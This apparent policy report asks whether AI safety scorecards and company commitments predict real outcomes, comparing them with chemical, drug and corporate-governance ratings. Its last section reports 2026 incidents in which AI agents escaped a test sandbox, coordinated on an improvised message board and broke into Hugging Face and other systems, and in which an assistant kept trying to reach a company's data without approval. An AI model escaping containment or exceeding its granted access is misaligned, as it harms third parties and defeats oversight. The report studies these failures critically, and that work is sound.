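In the early 2010s, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry group founded by American chemical engineers, asked its member companies which leading indicators they used. Of the 43 that replied, 41 used at least some. According to CCPS's *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey*, the four most common all concerned follow-up: overdue actions from audits (34 companies), overdue actions from hazard analyses (33), safety inspections completed on time (31) and actions closed after incident investigations (29).

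In the same survey, 31 companies also said which indicators worked best. Follow-up on actions was one of three areas that stood out, along with learning from near misses and getting senior managers to look at the numbers. Some companies had dropped indicators that they felt didn't improve performance, including the number of audit findings and of contractor audits.

This is practitioners' opinion, and they may favour overdue actions as an indicator partly because a computer can count them easily. The survey didn't compare any company's backlog with its later accidents. The closest test is Payne and colleagues' study of chemical sites, where prompt correction was associated with fewer later fires and spills, but it relied on employees' opinions. A study of closure records would need to check whether managers had fixed the faults or only marked them as fixed. It would also have to allow for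 how hard each site looks for faults, because a site that finds ten can fix them all more easily than one that finds 100.

CCPS defines the overdue rate as the number of overdue actions divided by the number currently due. A manager could improve that rate by moving the deadlines, so two of the most common indicators in the survey also count actions with an approved extension. AI developers have changed many of their commitments, so a fair score has to account for those changes too.

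### Drugs approved before the proof is in

Regulators depend on follow-through whenever they approve something before the evidence is complete. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do better.

Many of these trials run late. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general reported that confirmatory trials were still incomplete for 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals the FDA had granted. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late.

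The FDA was slow to act on bad results too. It approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found that the drug didn't work. FDA staff proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawals and the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

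A trial may be overdue because patients are reluctant to risk getting a placebo when their doctor can already prescribe the drug, so a delay doesn't show that the drug is unsafe or useless. But if the approval was a mistake, the delay leaves patients exposed for longer while the company earns money from the drug. The same problem would arise if a regulator let Alder launch on condition that it report on misuse six months later. Requiring the monitoring system to be running before the launch would be safer than relying on a promise to build one.

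### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI satisfied 25 and Apple satisfied four.

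A kept promise is informative only if it cost something to keep. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking and related measures, in many cases because they made no models that produce sound or pictures. Results were much worse where compliance is expensive or awkward. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the scores it describes add up to 17%.)

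The zeros are ambiguous, however. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company can guard its weights well and still get no credit because it hasn't said so publicly. The study therefore partly measures openness, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. All had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspect the first group scored higher because its existing practices were closer to what the White House wanted. If so, getting more commitments from the other companies wouldn't make them safer.

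### The Seoul commitments and Grok 4

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16 when the deadline arrived and found that ten hadn't publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F.

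Nine months later, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three from China. The two counts aren't directly comparable because the Midas Project checked whether companies had met each part of the promise, while the later count covered only whether they had published a framework.

Even whether a company has published a promised safety framework can be hard to judge. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, recorded in March 2025 that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but not published a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. A scorer has to decide whether each company kept, partly kept or broke its promise.

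xAI's record shows how much a date can reveal. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and said a final version would follow within three months, but the final version came out in August. In between, on July 9, it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a model card. The companies at Seoul had also promised to be open about how they applied their safety commitments, and a model card is the usual way to do this. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. An adviser to xAI, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The card appeared on August 20, six weeks after the release.

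In July, an outsider knew that xAI was late but couldn't tell whether it had been careless. If the tests took place and the results were reassuring, the missing card did not change the risk. But without the card, nobody outside xAI could check the decision while the model was new.

### How four developers loosened their pause pledges

The most important promise at Seoul was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company couldn't keep the risks below its own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The table lists the main argument for each company's approach alongside the criticism from the AI Safety Index's reviewers.

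| Company | What changed | Argument for flexibility | Reviewers' criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally | If careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace | The retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board" |
| OpenAI | Its 2025 Preparedness Framework allows weaker requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival | Requirements now depend on what competitors do |
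| Google DeepMind | Later versions of its Frontier Safety Framework loosened the pledge, and version 3.0 lets it weigh how much risk it adds relative to competitors | Safeguards protect society only if all the leading developers adopt them | It has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments |
| Meta | It weakened its commitment to pause | What matters is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | It narrows which risks count and keeps its thresholds undisclosed |

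Anthropic's pledge was always conditional. Stelling and colleagues point out that the previous version already said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, making Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Neither the reviewers nor the companies are neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The companies have an interest in these changes because every one of them makes it easier to keep releasing models.

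Much of the disagreement is about how risks combine. Suppose Birch's model is already on the market with a 5% chance of causing a serious break-in, and Alder is considering launching an equally risky one. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious break-in rises to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). If the criminals who would misuse Alder's model would otherwise have used Birch's, the chance stays close to 5%. The argument that Alder's launch adds little risk works only in the second case. Even then, a developer that relaxes its safeguards gives every rival with a similar clause a reason to relax theirs.

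Anthropic's argument is instead about who will lead the field later. It could be right, because a company that stopped for a year might lose the customers and researchers that let it influence everyone else. But the argument applies whenever a pause would set the company back, and the pledge was meant for those situations.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had publicly supported the option of a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that each would stop only if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the three had said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

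### When is a changed commitment a broken one?

Companies should be able to change their rules, because some of the early ones were badly designed. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, allows companies' approaches to evolve but requires them to explain their reasons in public updates. A company that changes a commitment without explaining why therefore breaks a promise, even if the new rule is better.

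Some changes fail this test. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and found weaker wording without a clear justification:

- **xAI** had committed in February 2025 to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version says only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted documents. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency became "we may notify".
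- **Google DeepMind** had defined one danger threshold as AI research speeding up substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The next version dropped both the number and the dates. It also replaced the names of three governance bodies with "appropriate governance function".

The researchers note that a company might simplify its public documents while improving what it does internally. By contrast, they credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it gave up the unilateral pause.

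When a developer changes a safety rule, the timing and the evidence usually show whether it is learning or abandoning the rule. Suppose Alder has promised to hold any launch if its filter lets through 1% or more of hacking requests. If its engineers discover in January that a third of the test requests are harmless, and they correct the test and publish both versions, Alder is learning. If Alder instead raises the limit to 3% on February 12, two days after testers report a rate of 2%, it has abandoned the rule the first time the rule required it to hold a launch.

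To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs a dated log with the old and new wording, the evidence behind the change, who approved it and which launches were pending. The log should also show how each version of the rule would apply to the company's recent and pending decisions. If the new rule permits a launch that the old one would have stopped, the company has accepted more risk, whatever its reasons. By that standard, Anthropic's change was a retreat, even though the company made it openly and gave reasons. Those reasons concerned competitors and included no finding that the danger was smaller than the company had thought.

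Without such a log, a company can improve its score by rewriting its framework. If Birch keeps six of its ten commitments and then deletes three of the four it broke, its share rises from 60% to 86% (6 / 7) although its conduct hasn't changed. The chemical companies' treatment of extensions suggests keeping deleted commitments in the total until their original due dates, which would leave Birch at 60%. Commitments replaced by something at least as strict could count as kept.

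### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, so a repeat of the Grok 4 launch could now break the law.

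The justifications could become the most useful record of follow-through that outsiders have. The penalties may work less well, because each company largely writes the rules it can be punished for breaking, and Stelling and colleagues say the law remains unclear on what counts as a violation. If Birch promises to delay a launch when 1% of hacking requests get through, a prosecutor needs only the test results to prove a breach. A promise to delay the launch when the risk is "unacceptable" would be harder to enforce, because she would have to prove what the word means.

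A fine smaller than the cost of delay makes this worse. If a month's delay would cost Birch $5 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't stop it from launching on time and breaking the precise rule. Its lawyers would still have a reason to recommend the vague rule, which removes the risk of a fine at no cost. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority.

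The European Union leaves companies somewhat less freedom. Developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which sets criteria their frameworks must meet. California could do something similar by requiring a measurable threshold for each severe risk.

Scorers can also stop rewarding vagueness by including commitments that nobody can check in the total. Suppose Alder and Birch each make 20 commitments. Alder makes 16 that are precise enough to check and keeps 13 of them, while Birch makes only four and keeps them all. Alder scores 81% and Birch 100% if scorers count only the checkable commitments, but Alder scores 65% and Birch 20% if they count all 20.

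## Do the scorecards measure what they claim, and do they survive being rewarded?

A company that deletes a broken promise raises its score without becoming safer. Scores can also be wrong when nobody manipulates them, so psychologists usually ask four questions about a new measure. The table shows what the two most detailed AI scorecards report on each question.

| Test | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's study |
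|---|---|---|
| Do scorers agree with one another? | No figure | No figure |
| Do the indicators cover the concept? | Lists its own gaps | Lists its own gaps |
| Do different scorecards agree? | No comparison of grades | Short comparison with two others |
| Does the score predict later harm? | Not tested | Not tested |

### Do scorers agree?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. Two team members separately decide whether a company meets each indicator. They agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 decisions in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), 85.3% of 1,400 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and 89.4% of 1,300 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

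Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who said yes to a third of the items at random, without reading anything, would agree 56% of the time (1/9 + 4/9). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 2023 edition reports 0.67, which researchers conventionally call substantial.

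Scorers can also agree and be wrong when neither has seen the relevant document. In 2025 the team showed companies their draft scores. On average, companies clarified or corrected the evidence on 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs' score rose by 19. A company that ignored its draft could have scored about ten points lower than if it had responded, even with the same practices.

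SaferAI's task is harder, since its researchers choose among seven levels instead of yes or no. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about the boundary between 25% and 50%. They revised their scores until few disagreements remained, but don't say how often they disagreed at first. The initial rate would be more informative, because the revision process was bound to reduce disagreement. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments, ambiguous wording, which also makes promises hard to enforce, was one of the main reasons their scorers initially disagreed.

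The Future of Life Institute could publish how much its reviewers' confidential grades differed without naming the reviewers. Readers could then tell a unanimous C from a C that was the average of a B and a D. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends that rating panels report a measure of agreement, but its own panel couldn't do so because nobody had kept the individual ratings.

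The same paper warns about the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a company colours every grade. One symptom is that scores on unrelated topics rise and fall together. In the AI Safety Index, the letter grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing have an average correlation of about 0.92 with one another. Their average correlation with the grade for current harms, which relies more on benchmark results, is about 0.72. Scores on the four dimensions of SaferAI's study have an average correlation of only 0.60, although they all concern a single document.

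These figures don't prove a halo effect. Companies that are careful about one thing may be careful about others, and the index includes several companies that failed almost everything, which pushes its correlations up. But SaferAI's researchers had to justify each score with a quotation, which leaves less room for a general impression to influence the score than giving a whole domain a single grade does.

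### What the indicators leave out

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Both scorecards leave out most of what happens in a release decision, and their publishers acknowledge other gaps.

SaferAI scores whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. Birch could set a danger threshold too high for any model to reach before launch, or promise audits by people with no relevant expertise, and get the same credit as Alder would for sensible versions. A developer may also drop a good threshold. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits on hacking tests. The final framework, published after Grok 4 launched, left the limits out.

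The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It often can't distinguish a company that hides good practices from one that has none. The institute therefore chose indicators for which evidence exists and left out others, such as how much companies invest in protecting model weights from theft. It also admits that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. This gap is serious because employees' views of safety were among the better predictors of harm in the workplace studies.

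In reply to a similar criticism, SaferAI says that companies ought to publish their commitments, so a weak framework deserves a low score whatever happens inside the company. This is a good argument for holding companies to account, but someone forecasting harm needs to know how often a company's documents make it look more or less careful than it is. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't tell this without independent audits.

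### Meta and Google DeepMind

Two scorecards that measure the same thing should rank companies in roughly the same order. SaferAI scores Meta just above Google DeepMind (21% to 20%), while AI Lab Watch scored Meta far below Google DeepMind (5% to 20%). SaferAI's one-point gap means little, because changing the score on a single criterion can move a company's total by a point.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on frameworks. Meta's framework commits the company more explicitly to working out how a catastrophe could happen and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also count safety research and model cards. On this view, the scorecards complement each other because they measure different things.

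That explanation may be incomplete. Even when reviewers for the AI Safety Index graded frameworks alone, using SaferAI's indicators, they put Google DeepMind (C) ahead of Meta (C−). The ranking may have changed because both companies had updated their frameworks since SaferAI scored them. The reviewers may also have read similar material differently.

The two scorecards otherwise agree fairly well. They rank the five companies that appear in both in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind are swapped. Two random rankings of five companies would match at least this closely only about 4% of the time. But the shared evidence makes the match less impressive, and five companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

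If the scorecards measure different things, nobody should treat any one of them as a general measure of safety. A company with strong promises and weak practices could do well on SaferAI's scorecard and badly on AI Lab Watch's, and averaging the two would hide the gap between promises and practices, which a regulator most needs to see.

### How noise hides a real relationship

Stelling and colleagues write that the industry could become substantially safer by adopting its best existing provisions, assuming that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. Testing whether scores predict outcomes would check that assumption, but the test could easily fail even if the assumption were correct, because errors in either the scores or the outcome data weaken the correlation between them.

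As a number, reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences instead of error. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*(score) × *R*(outcome))

where *r* is a correlation and *R* a reliability. Suppose the true correlation between the quality of developers' decisions and their safety is 0.5, which would be stronger than almost anything in the workplace studies. If the score has a reliability of 0.7 and the outcome 0.3, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √0.21, or about 0.23.

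Luck alone can produce a reliability as low as 0.3, even for something as concrete as a count of incidents. Suppose half of all developers average 0.35 incidents a year and the other half 1.65. The variance of these true rates is about 0.42, and luck adds a variance of 1, so one year's count has a reliability of 0.42 / 1.42, or 0.30. Over five years, luck partly evens out and the reliability rises to 0.68.

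The last column of the table shows how many developers a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship.

| Reliability of the score | Reliability of the outcome | Observed correlation | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 (one year of incidents) | 0.23 | 147 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 (one year of incidents) | 0.26 | 114 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 (five years of incidents) | 0.34 | 64 |

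Waiting for more incidents helps much more than scoring more carefully. But even 64 developers is seven times as many as the AI Safety Index covers.

Errors can also make a correlation too strong if they affect both measures in the same direction. For example, a company that has just had a scandal may get harsher grades from reviewers and closer attention from journalists, who then find more incidents.

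### Ratings of corporate governance

Investors have bought ratings of companies' conduct for decades, and researchers can test these ratings on thousands of companies. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) concluded in *Rating the ratings* that commercial ratings of corporate governance don't give shareholders useful information.

In a 2008 working paper, Daines and colleagues compared four ratings of US companies from the end of 2005 with later events. The samples ranged from 1,565 to 6,714 companies. Three of the ratings covered matters such as boards, executive pay and takeover defences, and the fourth, from Audit Integrity, focused on accounting. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest seller of such ratings, said its ratings could have helped investors avoid the losses at Enron and WorldCom.

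The ratings hardly agreed with one another, probably because they were measuring different things. One pair correlated at 0.48, but the other five pairs correlated at between −0.01 and 0.08. Random error is unlikely to be the main reason, because each rating correlated with itself a year later at between 0.56 and 0.85. If those figures reflect reliability, the formula above implies that any two ratings of the same quality should correlate at 0.56 or higher.

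GovernanceMetrics International's rating was the best predictor of restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. Of 1,489 companies, 108 later restated their earnings.

| Information used | Companies flagged | Flagged companies that restated | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial data only | 98 | 11 | 87 |
| Financial data and the rating | 240 | 28 | 212 |

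Adding the rating caught 17 more restatements but produced 125 more false alarms. Warnings were right 11% of the time without the rating and 12% with it. An investor who badly wanted to avoid restatements might still accept that trade, but the benefit is far smaller than the sellers promised.

ISS's rating, perhaps the best known of the four, predicted almost nothing and barely matched ISS's own advice to shareholders on how to vote. Audit Integrity's rating did best overall, with some ability to predict restatements, lawsuits and profits. It was built from accounting data to detect accounting problems, which suggests that a narrow AI score, such as one for the risk that criminals misuse a model for hacking, might predict better than a general safety grade.

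### Ratings of environmental conduct

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) tested the environmental ratings of KLD, a firm that advised ethical investors. KLD gave companies up to seven "strengths", such as recycling and pollution prevention, and up to seven "concerns", such as substantial emissions and trouble with regulators.

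In the 2007 version of the study, Chatterji and colleagues followed 588 US companies from 1991 to 2003. They compared KLD's ratings with spills and fines two years later, and with toxic emissions that the regulator had not yet published. After adjusting for each company's earlier performance, size and industry, they found that one extra concern was associated with 33% higher emissions, 50% higher fines and an increase in the chance of a major spill from 14.0% to 16.1%. Strengths had no clear relationship with any of these outcomes.

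KLD also missed many obvious cases. Of the 32 companies with the highest emissions for their size, it had flagged only 53% for substantial emissions.

This is a problem for AI scorecards, because they consist mostly of strengths, such as policies and tests, and record hardly any harm. KLD's concerns may have worked better than its strengths because they often reflected something a regulator had already measured, whereas a company with a strength such as a recycling programme can still pollute heavily.

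The pattern doesn't hold for everything KLD rated. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity and Corporate Governance* found that KLD's scores on those two topics predicted later performance, and that past performance didn't entirely explain this link.

In a later study, *"E" Ratings and Negative Environmental Performance*, Marshall, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) examined eight environmental ratings, including KLD's, from 2002 to 2020. They found that none consistently forecast enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), environmental lawsuits or toxic releases. Large downgrades in four of the ratings helped predict later trouble, but large upgrades were at best a mixed signal. Companies can often earn an upgrade with a new policy, while a large downgrade usually means something has gone wrong. A sharp fall in an AI company's score may likewise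 deserve more attention than a rise or the score itself.

### When companies work on their score

Ratings can improve behaviour even if they predict poorly. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) studied nearly 600 US companies around the time KLD began rating more of them. Companies that got poor initial ratings improved their environmental performance more than others did, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch website on sustainable business. They also cut their toxic emissions more than both well-rated and unrated companies, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015). Some of the gap may be natural recovery from an unusually bad year. Still, factories report these emissions to a regulator, so a company couldn't reduce them just by writing a better policy.

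An AI developer has easier ways to get a better score. Three kinds of distortion are likely once customers, investors or regulators reward that score.

**Effort moves to what scorers count.** Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of sites after the US government expanded the list of chemicals whose emissions they had to disclose. Large companies reduced their total emissions, but they didn't significantly reduce the most harmful ones, relative to smaller companies. The researchers suggest this could be a sign of greenwashing, though the most harmful chemicals may also be the hardest to replace.

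The AI Safety Index creates a similar temptation. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, publishing a whistleblowing policy would count for 1/24 of the total and outside testing before release for 1/36. A manager at Birch who cared only about the grade would publish the policy first, because it adds more to the grade and costs less.

**Companies can improve their documents without improving their practice.** Birch could raise its SaferAI score by copying its rivals' best provisions, without hiring any testers. Scores based on documents can change quickly. In the 2025 transparency index, companies gained almost ten points on average just by responding to their drafts. That gain was legitimate because the index measures disclosure, but the same gain on a safety score would be misleading if the company had changed only its paperwork. Daines and colleagues report anecdotal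 evidence that managers changed their practices to improve their governance ratings, even though those ratings predicted little.

**Companies disclose fewer faults.** Suppose Alder discovers that its model broke into a customer's network, and Alder could keep this secret. Reporting it might lower Alder's grade for major incidents from A to C and raise its grade for incident reporting from C to A. With equal weights, major incidents count for 1/54 of the overall score and incident reporting for 1/60. Alder would lose 0.037 points and gain 0.033 by reporting, so staying silent would give it a slightly higher score and also avoid bad press.

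OpenAI had a similar experience when it disclosed that its outside tests took place late and drew criticism that its rivals avoided. One case can't show that scorecards make companies disclose less, but a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to answer the next survey more cautiously.

### Audits, rotating indicators and credit for disclosure

Audits make it riskier to claim practices that don't exist. Suppose Birch would save $2 million on a launch by falsely claiming it had outside tests done, and an auditor checks one launch in ten. If the audit always detects the lie, the fine has to exceed $20 million for lying to lose money on average. Audits also have to be unannounced, because if Birch knew which launch the auditor would check, it could have real tests done for that one alone.

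Pollution data offer some indirect support for audits. American factories report their own toxic releases, but the EPA audits the reports and can seek civil or criminal penalties for false ones. Marshall and colleagues cite research that found little misreporting in these data, and a study that found many companies manipulate the carbon figures they disclose. The two kinds of data also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surprise.

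Scorecard publishers have no power to inspect developers. The European Commission's AI Office does, so it could check a random sample of the claims that developers make to the publishers.

Rotating the indicators makes a scorecard harder to prepare for. A publisher could list 100 good practices and, after the year had ended, draw 20 at random to score. Birch wouldn't know which 20 to work on. But random selection also adds noise. A company that followed half of the practices would score 50% on average, but its score would typically vary by about 10 points in either direction depending on which practices were drawn.

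Frequent changes to a scorecard also make it hard to compare one year with the next. The correlation between ISS's 2005 and 2006 scores for takeover defences was only 0.25, compared with 0.94 for a rival's scores. Companies rarely change these defences so quickly, and Daines and colleagues suspect that ISS had changed its model. SaferAI keeps its method fixed so that scores can be compared over time. A compromise would be to score a fixed set of indicators every year alongside a rotating set and publish the two results separately. If a company's fixed score rose much faster than its rotating score, the company would probably be working more to raise its grade than to improve safety.

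Credit for disclosure has to be large enough to matter. In the AI Safety Index, with equal weights, getting an A instead of an F for answering the survey raises the overall score by only 0.07 points. A stronger rule would ignore incidents that a company reports within a set time and count twice any that outsiders uncover first. However, more disclosure won't necessarily make scores more accurate. Marshall and colleagues found that environmental ratings were no more accurate for companies that disclosed more.

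## Did process scores predict the AI incidents of 2026, and what would be a fair test?

The Future of Life Institute published its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index in July. That same month, AI companies began to disclose that their agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had got into other organisations' systems without permission. The four highest-scoring companies all had incidents, and only one of the other five is known to have had anything similar. If high scores predicted safety, most of these incidents should have happened at the companies near the bottom of the index.

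### Scores and incidents side by side

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents found a way out, and between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used a message board they had improvised and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test would be scored. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

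| Company | Overall score | Unauthorised actions by agents, public since July 2026 | Who noticed or reported them | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Break-ins at three organisations; a fourth incident later | Probably Irregular for the first three; Anthropic disclosed all four | Irregular, for the first three |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Hugging Face, Australia's Medicare portal and others | Hugging Face noticed its break-in first; OpenAI found the Medicare one in old records | OpenAI |
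| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Break-ins at three companies | Irregular told Google; a newspaper told the public | Irregular |
| Meta | 1.32 | Hacking of real systems | Meta disclosed it | Irregular |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | None known | | |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | None known | | |
| xAI | 0.65 | 31 blocked attempts to reach a customer's data | The customer | Nobody; the product was in ordinary use |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | None known | | |
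| Mistral | 0.33 | None known | | |

In the xAI case, two copies of the company's assistant, Grok Bot, tried 31 times in five days to open email, calendars and other services at NewCore, a security company, without their users' approval. One user had turned down the bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and it started again the next morning, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* (2026). The case is milder than the others because NewCore's own software blocked every attempt, so the bots saw nothing. NewCore develops this kind of software, so it has an interest in finding such cases. The case is also worse in one way, because Grok Bot's support staff replied that the checks were part of the product's design. An off switch appeared eight days after NewCore's complaint, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests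 without user commands* (2026), which also reports the support staff's reply.

The statistical result depends on whether this case, a single software feature, is counted as an incident. Without it, the rank correlation between a company's score and whether it had an incident is 0.87, with higher-scoring companies more likely to have had one. With it, the correlation falls to 0.69. For nine companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to stand out from chance.

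### Why the best-graded companies had the incidents

Chance is still a poor explanation for the pattern, because four companies picked at random from the nine would be the top four only 1 time in 126. But there are better explanations than the idea that careful process causes harm.

The companies' models differ in capability. An agent has to be good at hacking to break out of a test environment, and several of the most capable developers are at the top of the index. DeepSeek didn't have a model among the ten most capable when the Future of Life Institute chose which companies to grade, but the institute kept it in the index because it was still investing in advanced AI.

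The companies also differ in how much they test. The incidents at the top four happened mostly while someone was training or testing a model, and the index gives credit for testing. OpenAI leads the index's risk assessment domain partly because it runs a broader set of tests. A company that never tests its models for hacking ability can't have an accident during such a test. In this narrow sense, good practice did create danger, which is a reason to review dangerous tests before they start. If companies skipped these tests, customers or criminals would be left to discover what the models can do.

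Incident counts also depend on who looks for incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of agents used inside AI companies, but the other five companies did not. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). Nobody outside Z.ai or Mistral knows what a similar study would find there.

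The four companies also provide less evidence than they seem to, because Irregular ran the tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta. A researcher might reasonably count one failure at Irregular and one at OpenAI, and two failures are too few to show a correlation.

Some of the events also happened too early to be predicted. The first break-ins by Claude and Gemini, and the first time OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a training run, happened before the index's evidence cutoff of June 3 but weren't yet public. Only the later events, such as the break-ins at Medicare and Hugging Face, could test the scores as a forecast.

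One way around the disclosure problem is to run the same tests on every company's models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as agents. It found large differences, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* (NDTV, 2026) reports that Mistral and the three Chinese companies, four of the index's bottom five, all develop open models. The tracker's result is therefore consistent with the index's ranking, unlike the pattern of disclosed incidents. But behaviour in a test is only a proxy for real-world harm, and Mistral says the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models.

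### Governance grades and current harms

Process scores look much better when compared with other grades in the same index. The index's governance grades mostly concern process, while its current harms grades draw on benchmark results and major incidents. The two sets of grades rank the nine companies similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 (0.83 after correcting for ties), comfortably above 0.7.

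However, the same panel oversaw both sets of grades, so the halo effect could explain part of the correlation. Some of the nine indicators of current harms also measure practices, such as watermarking, rather than harms. Most of the correlation comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored higher than the rest on both governance and current harms. Among the other six companies, the correlation is only about 0.35. For example, Z.ai and Mistral both got an F for governance, but Z.ai got a C− for current harms and Mistral got an F.

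The index therefore gives two correlations of similar strength that support opposite conclusions. Both are statistically significant, but a significance test can't show whether a correlation comes from a shared panel or from differences in how hard companies look for incidents.

### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face case can be examined more closely because OpenAI has published some of what its staff knew and when. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report, both published on August 26. The last column gives an indicator that could have recorded the weakness at the time.

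| Date | What happened | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission; the leaders handling the July response didn't grasp that the board existed or why it mattered | Share of warnings that reach someone who can stop the work |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test needn't stop | Share of serious alerts that pause the work until someone resolves them |
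| July 5–7 | Staff took a compromised service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the tests | Whether anyone tries to break a fix before the restart |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | Time from a restart to the next failure |
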